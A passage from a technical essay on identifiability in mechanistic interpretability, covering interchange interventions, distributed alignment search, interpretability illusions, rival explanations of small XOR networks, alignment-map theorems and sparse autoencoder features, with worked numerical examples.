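Even a stronger theorem that guaranteed recovery of salt and pressure themselves would not determine the direction of the arrow between them, because the noise is Gaussian. If the noise were non-Gaussian, LiNGAM could find the direction, but only from the variables themselves, not from an unknown linear mixture of them. The latent-variable theorems described earlier use interventions to identify the real variables, and the analyst has no such interventions on the world when a network is trained only to predict labels or the next token.

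## What full access to a network settles and what it leaves open

The theorems about latent variables rely on interventions that analysts can seldom perform on the world. Inside a trained network, anyone who has the weights can perform them. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, contrast networks with weather, brains and economies for this reason. Researchers can measure and set every small variable in a network "with perfect precision and accuracy". For the computational graph, this removes the obstacles described in earlier sections:

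| Obstacle in the world | Inside a network |
|---|---|
| Markov equivalent graphs | The code gives the direction of every arrow |
| Hidden common causes | Researchers can record every activation |
| Weak experiments, or experiments with unknown targets | Researchers can set any activation to any value |
| Small samples | Researchers can run as many inputs as they can afford |
| Nobody can observe one person on two diets | The same input can run with and without an intervention |

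With full access to a network, there is no identifiability problem for its computational graph. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) defines this graph as the full causal graph of how the network turns inputs into outputs.

The graph still explains very little about how a network computes its output. The Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with a small network that adds three numbers using three hidden neurons. Every input has an arrow to every hidden neuron, and every hidden neuron has an arrow to the output. The arrows are the same whether the network adds the first two numbers and then the third, starts with the last two, or never computes a partial sum.

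To state such a hypothesis, a researcher must choose variables. Mueller and colleagues survey the options, which include single neurons, whole layers, attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) and directions in activation space, to which many neurons contribute. The computational graph gives no reason to prefer any of these, and some critics consider the choice subjective.

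### An interchange intervention on a small equality task

Geiger and colleagues test hypotheses of this kind on a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes. The correct output is True if both pairs match or if neither does, and False if only one does. The obvious high-level explanation has two intermediate variables, one for whether the first pair matches and one for whether the second does, and outputs True when their values are equal.

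An alignment map specifies which activations stand for each of these variables and which activation values count as yes or no. In a network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, four neurons in the first hidden layer stand for the first variable and four others stand for the second.

An interchange intervention tests the map by transplanting activations from one run of the network, the source, into another, the base. Here is one example:

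| Run | First pair matches? | Second pair matches? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: triangle, triangle; triangle, square | Yes | No | False |
| Source: square, triangle; triangle, triangle | No | Yes | False |
| Base, with the first variable taken from the source | No | No | True |

The last row is the explanation's prediction. To test it on the network, a researcher does the following:

1. Run the source input and record the four neurons that stand for the first variable.
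2. Run the base input, but overwrite those four neurons with the recorded values.
3. Let the later layers finish the computation, and check whether the output is True.

Both ordinary runs give False, so a match is evidence about the mechanism that no ordinary output could provide. Under this map, the explanation is a causal abstraction of the network if every intervention the map covers has matching effects in both. With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, which give 6,561 pairs of base and source for each variable, and 531,441 combinations when the two variables take their values from separate sources. Geiger and colleagues checked them all by computer, and the hand-built network passed.

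Trained networks seldom match an explanation perfectly, so interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures the share of interchange interventions in which the network gives the output that the explanation predicts. A score needs to be compared with a baseline, because neurons with no effect on the output would still score 56% if the shapes are random. In 5/9 of cases, the source and the base have the same value for the first variable, so swapping it should change nothing.

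### Distributed alignment search

The hand-built network keeps its two variables in separate neurons, but a trained network need not. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example in which each neuron mixes two variables. The network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output True only if both are 1. It computes

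- H₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
- H₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and outputs True if H₁ + H₂ exceeds 1.8. This gives the right answer for all four inputs.

Suppose a researcher takes H₁ to stand for the first input and H₂ for the second. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), replacing the first variable should give True. In the network, H₁ becomes 0.60 and H₂ stays at 0.94. The sum is 1.54, so the output is False. The map fails on this pair but succeeds on the other 15 base-source pairs, so its IIA is 94%.

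The two hidden values are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If the researcher rotates them back, replaces the first coordinate and then restores the rotation, the replacement works for all 16 pairs. The explanation was correct, and the only error was in the alignment map.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find such rotations. The researcher proposes an explanation and chooses a layer. DAS then adjusts the rotation, keeping the network's weights fixed, so that interchange interventions produce the outputs that the explanation predicts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classes this as a "what-then-where" strategy, because the researcher specifies the algorithm before searching for its location in the network. In the original method, the researcher also decides how many dimensions each variable gets, but a later version, in *Interpretability at Scale*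 (2023), learns this.

Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to networks trained on the equality task. They compared three explanations, all of which give the correct output for every input. These are the best IIA scores in the first hidden layer, where 0.5 is about chance:

| Intermediate variables in the explanation | DAS | Search over groups of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.60 |
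| Whether the first pair matches | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The interventions rule out the third explanation, which would have been impossible using ordinary outputs alone. The first two explanations are compatible, since the second only leaves out a variable. The search over groups of neurons would have led a researcher to reject the right explanation.

Even a perfect IIA can be misleading about what a network stores. In a second experiment, the language model BERT classified whether one sentence follows from another, for example whether a man in a taxi is a man in a car. Using DAS, Geiger and colleagues found a part of layer 9 that appeared to store whether the first word entails the second, with an IIA of 1.00. But they could split this part into two pieces that stored the words themselves, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The two words determine the entailment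 relation, so swapping both words also swaps the relation. The same check on the equality network gave an IIA of only 0.51, which suggests that this network stores the relation and not just the objects.

The search can also succeed too easily. On untrained networks, DAS could raise the IIA when the hidden layer was far larger than the input, but not when the layer was small. More flexible alignment maps make this problem much worse, and even a perfect IIA can then be trivial.

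### Activations that no input produces

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the space that DAS constructs as one part for each variable, plus a remainder for activity that doesn't affect behaviour. An interchange intervention takes one part from the source run and everything else from the base run. Both runs are real, but there may be no input that produces the combination.

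Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show what can go wrong in a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 2h₂ + h₃

so the network simply returns x. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect, which makes it "disconnected". The second could affect the output but is always 0, which makes it "dormant". Only the third seems to carry the signal.

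With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, a researcher can replace only the base activations' component along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally with the source's component. This changes the base activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as the researcher would expect if this direction carried the input. But the swap produces this output by setting h₂ to 2, a value it never takes in normal use.

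Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. They used sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and that later heads use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8, a block of neurons, seemed to contribute almost nothing.

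The researchers swapped activations between sentences that differ only in the order of the two names. In the table, 100% means the swap eliminated the model's average preference for the correct name, and a score above 100% means the swap reversed that preference.

| What the researchers swapped | Fall in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole layer-8 MLP | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in it, found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
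| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream, found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Swapping one direction in the MLP had a much larger effect than swapping the whole MLP. This can happen because a whole-MLP swap uses activations that a real sentence produces, while swapping a single direction combines parts of the activations from two sentences. Removing the disconnected part of the direction, which by definition cannot influence the output on its own, also eliminated most of the effect. Makelov and colleagues conclude that this direction is an "interpretability illusion". They regard the direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, as a genuine part of the mechanism. A similar check on that direction reduced its effect only to 127.5%.

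Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions.

For the three-unit network, the objection is correct, and Makelov and colleagues concede in a footnote that the distinction there is artificial. The component of (x, 0, x) along the combined direction is x/√2, and the output weight on that direction is √2, so it contributes exactly x to the output. We can rotate the hidden units so that this direction is one axis, and choose the other two axes so that one is disconnected and the other dormant. The "illusory" direction then carries the signal, just as h₃ did in the old coordinates, so full access to the network gives no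 reason to prefer either description.

Makelov and colleagues reply that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components, such as the MLP and the residual stream. They also argue that if the direction were genuine, nearly every MLP between two communicating components would have to contain a pair of signals that cancel exactly, which they find implausible. This seems a good reason to prefer their reading of GPT-2, but it relies on an assumption about how trained networks are organised, much like the faithfulness assumption in causal discovery, and the swaps do not establish that assumption.

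### Backup pathways

Networks can also compensate for an intervention. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues, who found that disabling one component of a large language model can cause later components that are normally inactive to perform its function.

A small example shows how this complicates a causal claim. Component A switches on when a signal is present. Component B switches on only if the signal is present and A is off. The network answers "yes" if either is on. On a prompt with the signal:

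| Intervention | A | B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | On | Off | Yes |
| Disable A | Off | On | Yes |
| Disable B | On | Off | Yes |
| Disable A and keep B off | Off | Off | No |

On a prompt without the signal, switching on either component produces a "yes", so each is sufficient for the answer. Neither is necessary, so a researcher who disables one component at a time would conclude that neither matters. Yet in normal use A alone produces the answer, which can be seen only in the last row.

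For this reason, Joshi and colleagues warn in their 2026 position paper against calling a component "the mechanism" just because changing it changes the output. They recommend testing both whether a component can restore a behaviour and whether removing it destroys the behaviour. In the example, a researcher would also need to disable the components together. These experiments are possible in principle, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets.

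The result also depends on how the researcher disables a component. Suppose a head outputs 5 on every prompt and later layers rely on that constant. Setting the head's output to zero could ruin the network's output, while replacing it with the head's output on another prompt would change nothing. The first experiment shows that the network needs the head, and the second shows that the head carries no information about the prompt. Mueller and colleagues note that researchers use both methods, as well as replacement with random noise, and that each tends to uncover different components.

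### Concepts that always occur together

The experiments so far take their activations from prompts, and the prompts come from the world. Suppose a researcher gave GPT-2 only sentences in which the name to predict comes first, as "Mary" does in the sentence above. Two explanations would then fit perfectly:

- The model predicts the first name.
- The model predicts the name that occurs only once.

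Interchange interventions between these sentences could not distinguish the explanations, because the answer is always the first name and the repeated name is always the second. One sentence beginning "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave" would distinguish them, since the first explanation predicts "John" and the second predicts "Mary".

Joshi and colleagues point out that if every honest text in a collection is also formal, a direction in activation space that appears to represent honesty could equally represent formality. The label depends on which texts the researcher chose to compare. This problem is easy to fix for names but harder to fix for concepts such as honesty.

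Full access to the activations does not solve this problem. A researcher can set the activations to any values, but needs example texts that are honest but informal to know which values represent that combination. If no such texts exist, someone has to write them. If honesty and formality always occurred together in the training data too, the network may never have learned to represent them separately, in which case neither "honesty" nor "formality" is the right label for what it learned.

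### Why not run causal discovery on the activations?

It is usually a mistake to record a network's activations on many prompts and run an algorithm such as PC on them to find the graph. One reason is that the computational graph is already known. Another is that exact determinism makes PC give wrong results, as it did in the garden-path example, and *Causal Abstraction* treats networks as deterministic, with no noise terms inside them.

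If an input x determines a first activation, h₁ = 2x, which determines a second, h₂ = h₁ + 1, the true graph is x → h₁ → h₂. Any one of these variables fixes the other two, so each pair is independent given the third. PC deletes the line between the first pair it tests, then the line between the second. It keeps the last line because neither variable has another neighbor left to condition on. The order of the tests therefore determines which line remains, and it may connect x and h₂, which have no arrow between them in the true graph.

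The same problem arises in networks of any size. Conditioning on the whole input makes every activation constant, and therefore independent of every other activation, including those it is joined to by an arrow. Recording only some of the activations avoids exact determinism in some cases, but the unrecorded activations then act as hidden common causes.

A researcher could restore faithfulness by adding independent random noise to each activation. But adding noise is an experiment on the network, and anyone who can do that can also intervene on the activations directly and observe what changes. Recorded activations can still suggest which interventions to try first.

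### Whether counterfactuals are knowable

Researchers disagree about whether anyone can answer counterfactual questions about a network. Joshi and colleagues call counterfactual claims "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". But a trained network is a fully known structural causal model, and Yang and Bareinboim state that one can compute every quantity at all three of Pearl's levels from such a model.

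Joshi and colleagues explain their view with an example. A language model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and outputs "Paris". What would it have output if its layer-5 activations had been those it computes for "The Colosseum is in"? Pearl's method for such questions has three steps:

1. Abduction: infer from what happened the values of all the noise terms in this case.
2. Action: set the variable in question to its new value.
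3. Prediction: recompute the outcome with the noise terms unchanged.

Joshi and colleagues argue that swapping activations performs only the second step, and that the other two need a structural model. They therefore count DAS as evidence about interventions, not counterfactuals.

For raw activations, however, the network supplies that model. Its internal operations have no unknown noise, so the first step requires only the prompt and, if the network samples its output, the random numbers it used. The researcher can keep these fixed, change the layer-5 activations and run the rest of the network to get the exact answer to the counterfactual question.

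High-level variables are different, as the network with two rotated inputs shows. On the input (0, 1) it outputs False. Would it have output True if the first variable had been 1? Suppose the alignment map assigns that variable to the neuron H₁. Two inputs have a first value of 1, and they give H₁ different values:

| Source of the new value | H₁ | H₁ + H₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input (1, 0) | 0.94 | 1.88 | True |
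| Input (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.54 | False |

Each row is a correct answer to a question about H₁, but the question about the first variable has no single answer under this map. Under the rotated map, both sources give True. A high-level counterfactual is therefore determined only relative to an alignment map, and only if all activation values that are equivalent under the map lead to the same output.

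So Yang and Bareinboim's statement holds for raw activations, but Joshi and colleagues' warning applies to most of the claims interpretability researchers want to make. For example, the claim "The model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful" is about a high-level variable. Its truth depends on which activations count as recognising harm, and rerunning the network cannot determine which ones do.

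Some claims about individual components are also ambiguous. In the backup example, "the network would not have output yes without A" is false if B can respond to A's removal and true if B is held fixed. A researcher can compute both answers exactly but has to specify which case the claim is about.

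## Experiments in which incompatible explanations fit one network

High-level claims about a network depend on an alignment map, so it matters how many maps and explanations would pass the same test. Nobody can try them all in a language model. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* uses networks small enough to search exhaustively, and rarely finds just one explanation that passes.

### Two ways to search an XOR network

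The main example is a network with two inputs (A and B), two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It learned to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. A complete explanation must identify the logic gates the network uses to compute XOR and the neurons that hold their results.

Researchers usually look for such explanations in one of two ways, and the paper tries both. A "where-then-what" search begins with a circuit:

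1. List every set of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output.
2. Run each set on its own, with the rest of the network removed, and keep it if all its answers are right.
3. Go through the neurons of each surviving circuit, layer by layer, and list every logic gate that fits. A gate fits a neuron if some cut-off on the activation separates the cases where the gate gives 1 from those where it gives 0.

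A "what-then-where" search, such as distributed alignment search, begins with an algorithm:

1. Write down a formula for XOR, such as "A or B, but not both".
2. Try every way of assigning neurons to the formula's intermediate steps.
3. Keep an assignment if its IIA is 100%.

The circuit-first search found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. The algorithm-first search tried only two formulas and found 159 perfect assignments, including some for each formula. (This count leaves out any assignment that is contained in a larger one.)

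The paper calls two explanations of the same behaviour incompatible if they come from the same search strategy but differ in the algorithm or in which neurons implement it. This excludes harmless cases, such as a coarse and a detailed account of one mechanism.

The figure of 159 is unusually high. In a larger batch of networks of this size, each trained on one simple gate, the algorithm-first search found 2.7 algorithms and about 10 assignments per network on average. The circuit-first search found about 107,000 interpretations. The counts differ so much partly because only the algorithm-first search intervenes on the network's activations.

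### What the rival explanations disagree about

The paper's appendix lists conflicting explanations of another XOR network, including 24 interpretations of one circuit. In that circuit, the first neuron of the first hidden layer is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one input is 1, and least active when both are 1. With a cut-off of 0.321, the neuron computes "neither input is 1". With a cut-off of −0.003, it computes "the inputs are not both 1". Both labels are accurate, but each leaves out a difference in the neuron's activity. Describing the neuron as counting the 1s would cover both, but the search allowed only variables with two values.

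The 24 interpretations use only six sets of cut-offs, with four interpretations for each set. Interpretations with the same cut-offs agree about every state that an input can produce. For example, let P and Q be the two neurons that the circuit uses in the second hidden layer. One interpretation says the output is "not P", and another says it is "Q and not P":

| Inputs | P | Q | "Not P" | "Q and not P" |
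|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No input gives this state | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An interchange intervention can create the missing state by taking P from a run where only one input is 1 and Q from a run where both inputs are 1. The circuit will then output either 1 or 0, so at least one of the two interpretations must fail. Both passed the circuit-first search only because it doesn't test whether an explanation predicts the result of an intervention, and this weakness accounts for a large part of the search's count.

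The algorithm-first search, which uses interventions, was much more selective on this network. Only four of 56 formulas for XOR passed, with 12 neuron assignments in total. In all 12, the second neuron of the first hidden layer stands for "A and B" or its negation. The 24 interpretations of the circuit had left open whether this neuron computes "not both" or "neither". The two searches aren't perfectly comparable, since one tested the whole network and the other a circuit on its own, but it seems that interventions made it possible to tell which of the two the neuron computes, when recorded activations had not.

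Two of the four formulas are really the same explanation:

- not (A and B), and also (A or B)
- not [(A and B) or not (A or B)]

They use the same neurons with the labels 0 and 1 exchanged, and they predict the same result for every swap.

Some of the disagreement is true non-uniqueness, although the surviving explanations still agree about one neuron. The formulas above pass whether "A or B" is assigned to the first neuron or the third. The two longer formulas use both neurons, as separate copies of "A or B", and add a step in the second hidden layer. The shorter formulas may therefore be incomplete descriptions of a network with a redundant part. All of these explanations still have an IIA of 100%, so a researcher who stopped at the first one would have no sign that the others existed.

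### Wider networks, more tasks and a digit classifier

The number of explanations grows quickly with the size of the network. These are the medians for networks trained on a single gate, leaving out those where the search found nothing:

| Neurons per hidden layer | Circuit first | Algorithm first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

The circuit-first figures are lower bounds because the search skipped circuits that keep more than 70% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit.

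Two other changes reduced the number of explanations, but neither brought it close to one. When networks of the original width learned several gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, but not clearly beyond that. The researchers had expected a fall because learning more gates leaves a network with less spare capacity. Training to a much lower error also slightly reduced the number of algorithms that passed.

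For a more complex task, the researchers trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It had two hidden layers of 128 neurons, followed by three layers of three. They could not search the whole network, so they searched only the small final part and found 3,209 circuits that reproduce its output. If the earlier part contains at least one valid circuit, that circuit can be joined to any of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits.

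This is weak evidence about what happens at larger scale, because the part they searched was as small as the XOR networks. It does show that competing circuits also occur outside logic-gate tasks.

A language model might have fewer rival explanations because it learns a vast number of tasks, which should leave less spare capacity for each. The tests can also be harder. An XOR circuit has to get only four answers right, apart from some noise in the inputs, while researchers can test a circuit in a language model on thousands of prompts and compare the exact probabilities it gives. But language models are also far wider than the networks in these experiments, where width had the largest effect on the number of explanations. Nobody has measured the net effect. The paper argues that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models should show why, which is reasonable, but its counts don't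 tell us how many explanations a large model has.

### A theorem about unrestricted alignment maps

The maps in these experiments assigned whole neurons to variables, and distributed alignment search allows rotations as well. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if an alignment map can be any invertible function of a layer's activations. They prove that any algorithm for a task then has a perfect alignment with any network that meets five conditions:

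- The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always give different activations.
- In every layer, for each possible output, some setting of the activations produces it.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with a neuron to spare in every layer.
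- The network solves the task, so it agrees with the algorithm on ordinary inputs.

These conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second condition holds almost surely for untrained transformers that compute with unlimited precision. The third can fail in theory, but they cite evidence that language models can in practice produce every word in their vocabulary.

XOR can illustrate the proof. Suppose a researcher claims that a network copies A into a variable V and then computes the XOR of V and B. The alignment map can number the inputs and write each number in two coordinates:

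| Input (A, B) | Coordinate for V | Spare coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 1 | 4 | 4 |

A 3 or a 4 in the coordinate for V means that V is 1. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, replacing the base's coordinate for V with the source's gives the pair (4, 2), which no input produces. The researcher's algorithm predicts an output of 0, because V and B are now both 1.

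The map has to convert (4, 2) back into activations before the rest of the network can run. Nothing determines which activations these should be, so the researcher can pick some that make the network output 0. The third condition guarantees that such activations exist. The researcher can choose the right activations for each of the 12 mixed pairs, which gives an IIA of 100%. Someone with a different algorithm could make different choices and also get 100%.

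The full proof does this one layer at a time. With infinitely many inputs, it also requires enough spare activations. There are enough because the swaps create only countably many new combinations, while uncountably many activations lead to any given output.

In the example, the map performs the computation that the algorithm attributes to the network. It contains a table of the right answer for every swap, so the network only has to be able to produce each answer. The theorem therefore shows that IIA with unrestricted maps is an uninformative test, because every algorithm that solves the task would pass it, and not that a network runs every algorithm at once.

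### Aligning algorithms with untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues also checked whether such maps can be learned in practice, again using the hierarchical equality task, with its two pairs of objects. With linear maps, IIA for the correct explanation fell substantially in the third layer, which would suggest that the network no longer stores the two equalities there in a simple form. With non-linear maps, which were small neural networks, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The type of map could therefore lead a researcher to opposite conclusions about where the network stores these variables.

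The most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80% even on networks with random weights, which could not do the task. The theorem does not cover these results, because its fifth condition requires the network to solve the task. They are possible because the map can affect the network's output only after a swap. Without a swap, the map converts the activations into its own coordinates and straight back, so a random network's output stays the same.

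IIA stayed at about 50%, or chance, with every type of map for only one algorithm, which first copies the first object. Further experiments suggested that the networks contained the necessary information but that the non-linear maps were too small to use it.

The researchers then turned to Pythia, a family of language models with snapshots available from throughout training. The task was again to complete a sentence with the name that occurs only once. The algorithm's one intermediate variable recorded the order of the names. A non-linear map aligned this algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Such a map also aligned the algorithm, though less accurately, with the two smallest models after training, which had never learned the task.

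The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000 of its training. The results for different maps were:

| Alignment map | IIA on the 410-million-parameter model |
|---|---|
| Linear | Close to perfect only after full training |
| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
| Non-linear, 4 layers | High for most of training, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, 8 layers | Close to perfect at every step, even before training |

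The linear map's IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy, so it seems to measure something the model learned. The eight-layer map's IIA gives no information about what the model learned.

### What limits on the map restore

Sutter and colleagues note that their theorem proves a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs. They describe the map in the proof as a form of extreme overfitting. In their experiments, maps worked on new sentences containing familiar names, but IIA was low when the test sentences used names that were not in the map's training data. Testing on new names can therefore expose a map that has merely memorised answers.

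The other remedy is to allow only simple maps. If the map has to be linear, an algorithm can fail the test, as every algorithm tried on the equality task did in at least some layer. But this restriction is sound only if the network encodes the relevant variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this assumption is sometimes false, for example for the grammatical structure of sentences. A linear search may miss a variable that the network encodes non-linearly, and a more flexible search may find a variable whether or not the network encodes it.

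They call this the non-linear representation dilemma and don't claim to solve it. They lean towards linear maps because linear IIA closely matched accuracy during training, but they say they cannot turn that intuition into a formal argument. The linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task by itself.

The assumption plays the same role here as non-Gaussian noise does in LiNGAM. It rules out enough rivals to make the answer informative.

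### Explanations found in random networks

Comparing a trained network with a random one can expose many kinds of weak tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs. Some regions looked significant by chance because the analysis tested so many and did not correct for this.

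The paper collects similar results from interpretability. Researchers have obtained plausible explanations from networks with random weights using several methods:

- Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that matter most, can look just as convincing after someone randomises the weights.
- Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations, can recover grammatical information from random networks.
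- Sparse autoencoders can find features that seem interpretable in untrained transformers.

As a correction, Méloux and colleagues propose applying the same method to many copies of the network with random weights and counting how often a copy scores at least as well as the trained original. They tried this on BERT, using probes that predict whether a film review is positive or negative. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 20 random copies. When the probes predicted parts of speech instead, those on the middle layers did significantly better than those in the random copies.

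The sentiment result is weaker than it sounds. The test's p-value is

(1 + number of random copies that do at least as well) / (1 + number of copies)

With 20 random copies, the p-value can't be lower than 1/21, or about 0.048, so a layer counts as significant at the 5% level only if it beats every copy. The trained model's advantage also grew in the later layers, so a test with several hundred copies might well have found a difference.

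A random network's high score on this task is unsurprising because its activations still depend on the words in the review, and a probe can learn that certain words go with good or bad reviews. As with the orbit networks, the high score does not show that the network uses this information.

Méloux and colleagues trace most such failures to non-identifiability. That seems too broad. When a method finds structure in a random network, the result is a false positive or an answer to an easier question than the researcher intended. Either can occur without two incompatible explanations of the trained network. In the XOR experiments, by contrast, several explanations of the same trained network passed a test based on interventions, and a comparison with random networks would not have helped choose between them.

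The two problems share some remedies. Méloux and colleagues recommend asking questions that better distinguish between candidate explanations, and allowing a less flexible set of candidates. The swap that separates "not P" from "Q and not P" is an example of the first, and the restriction to linear maps is an example of the second.

### Features that change with the size of the dictionary

Explanations can also differ because researchers start from different variables. With a sparse autoencoder, for example, the researcher chooses how many features the dictionary has. Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the network's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. By "canonical" they mean unique, complete and impossible to divide further.

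They compared eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and two for a larger model, Gemma 2 2B. In a procedure they call stitching, they added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured how well the smaller one then reconstructed the activations. The results depended on how similar the new feature was to those already in the dictionary:

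- Features unlike any existing one usually reduced the error, so they carried information that the smaller dictionary had missed.
- Features similar to existing ones usually increased the error, because the dictionary then counted the same information twice. Replacing the old features with the similar new ones generally improved the reconstruction.

So the smaller dictionaries are incomplete. This alone does not make the explanations conflict, since a short list can be correct about everything it includes.

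A more serious problem is that larger dictionaries combine features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so describing a blue square takes two active features. A dictionary of nine can have one for each combination, so a blue square takes only one. Both reconstruct every activation equally well, but training rewards descriptions with fewer active features, so it will favour the combinations if there is room for nine, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

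Leask and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. They trained a second autoencoder on the features of the first to see whether those features were combinations of others. For example, a feature for Einstein broke down into features including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The parts resembled features of smaller dictionaries.

The variables here are not unique under the criteria that the autoencoder optimises. Reconstruction and sparsity don't determine whether "blue square" is one variable or two, and the answer depends heavily on the researcher's choice of dictionary size. The criteria are also weak because they ignore what the network does with its activations. Interventions could test whether later layers respond to blue in the same way whatever the shape. If they do, that would be a reason to treat colour as a separate variable. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical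 features exist, and they recommend trying several dictionary sizes and keeping the one that works best for the task.

### Comparing networks without choosing an explanation

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks have the same explanation, without specifying what that explanation is. This avoids choosing between rival explanations of a single network. They define two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

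Nobody can list every such network, so their method, called Congruity, uses a sample:

1. Make a variant of each network by changing components that don't contribute to the behaviour. The variant should still use the same algorithm.
2. Measure how closely a linear function can convert the activations of one network into those of another.
3. Check whether each network is more similar to its own variant than to the other network.
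4. Repeat with new variants.

If each network is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0. If this happens only half the time, the comparison can't tell the networks apart, and the score is 1.

Sun and Toneva first tested the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and built 100 transformers for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Scores averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. All the networks were at least 96% accurate, so their outputs alone would hardly have distinguished them.

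They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task with two names. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models of two sizes share one circuit and that Pythia models share a different one. The congruity scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If such results are reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one.

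The evidence from the hand-written algorithms is stronger. Models in the same family have similar designs and training data, which could make their activations similar even if their algorithms differed. The transformers that implemented the same hand-written algorithm had different architectures and weights, so their similarity is harder to attribute to shared design or training.

The method doesn't fully avoid non-uniqueness. To make a variant, a researcher must start with a circuit in order to know which components can change without affecting the algorithm. Sun and Toneva used circuits from the earlier studies, and a different circuit for the same behaviour could lead to different variants.

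Their theory also needs a limit on alignment maps. They prove that if two networks have similar activations, their explanations must be nearly equivalent, but the guarantee weakens as the explanations become more abstract and more networks count as implementing them. If every map is allowed, Sutter and colleagues' theorem implies that almost any network implements any algorithm for its task, so the comparison can no longer distinguish sorting from counting.

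## Which interpretability claims need identifiability

Several incompatible explanations can pass the same test on one network, but whether this matters depends on what a researcher wants to claim. Take a language model that refuses harmful requests. A researcher who studies its activations might make any of these claims:

| Claim | What it is about | Evidence that suffices | What must be identifiable |
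|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness is decodable from this layer | Activations and labels on one kind of prompt | A classifier's accuracy on new prompts of that kind | Nothing about the mechanism |
| Changing this activation changes how often the model refuses | One edit, on one kind of prompt | An experiment that makes the edit | The edit's average effect, which the experiment measures directly |
| This is the mechanism of refusal | How the network normally decides whether to refuse | Interventions on which rival explanations disagree, with a limit on alignment maps | The explanation, apart from differences that don't matter for the purpose |
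| The finding will hold on new prompts | Prompts that nobody has tested | Tests on varied prompts, and a reason to expect others to be similar | The prediction, which must be the same under every explanation that fits |
| The model's internals show what makes requests harmful | People, and what they do with the answers | Evidence about the world | The relevant part of the data-generating graph |

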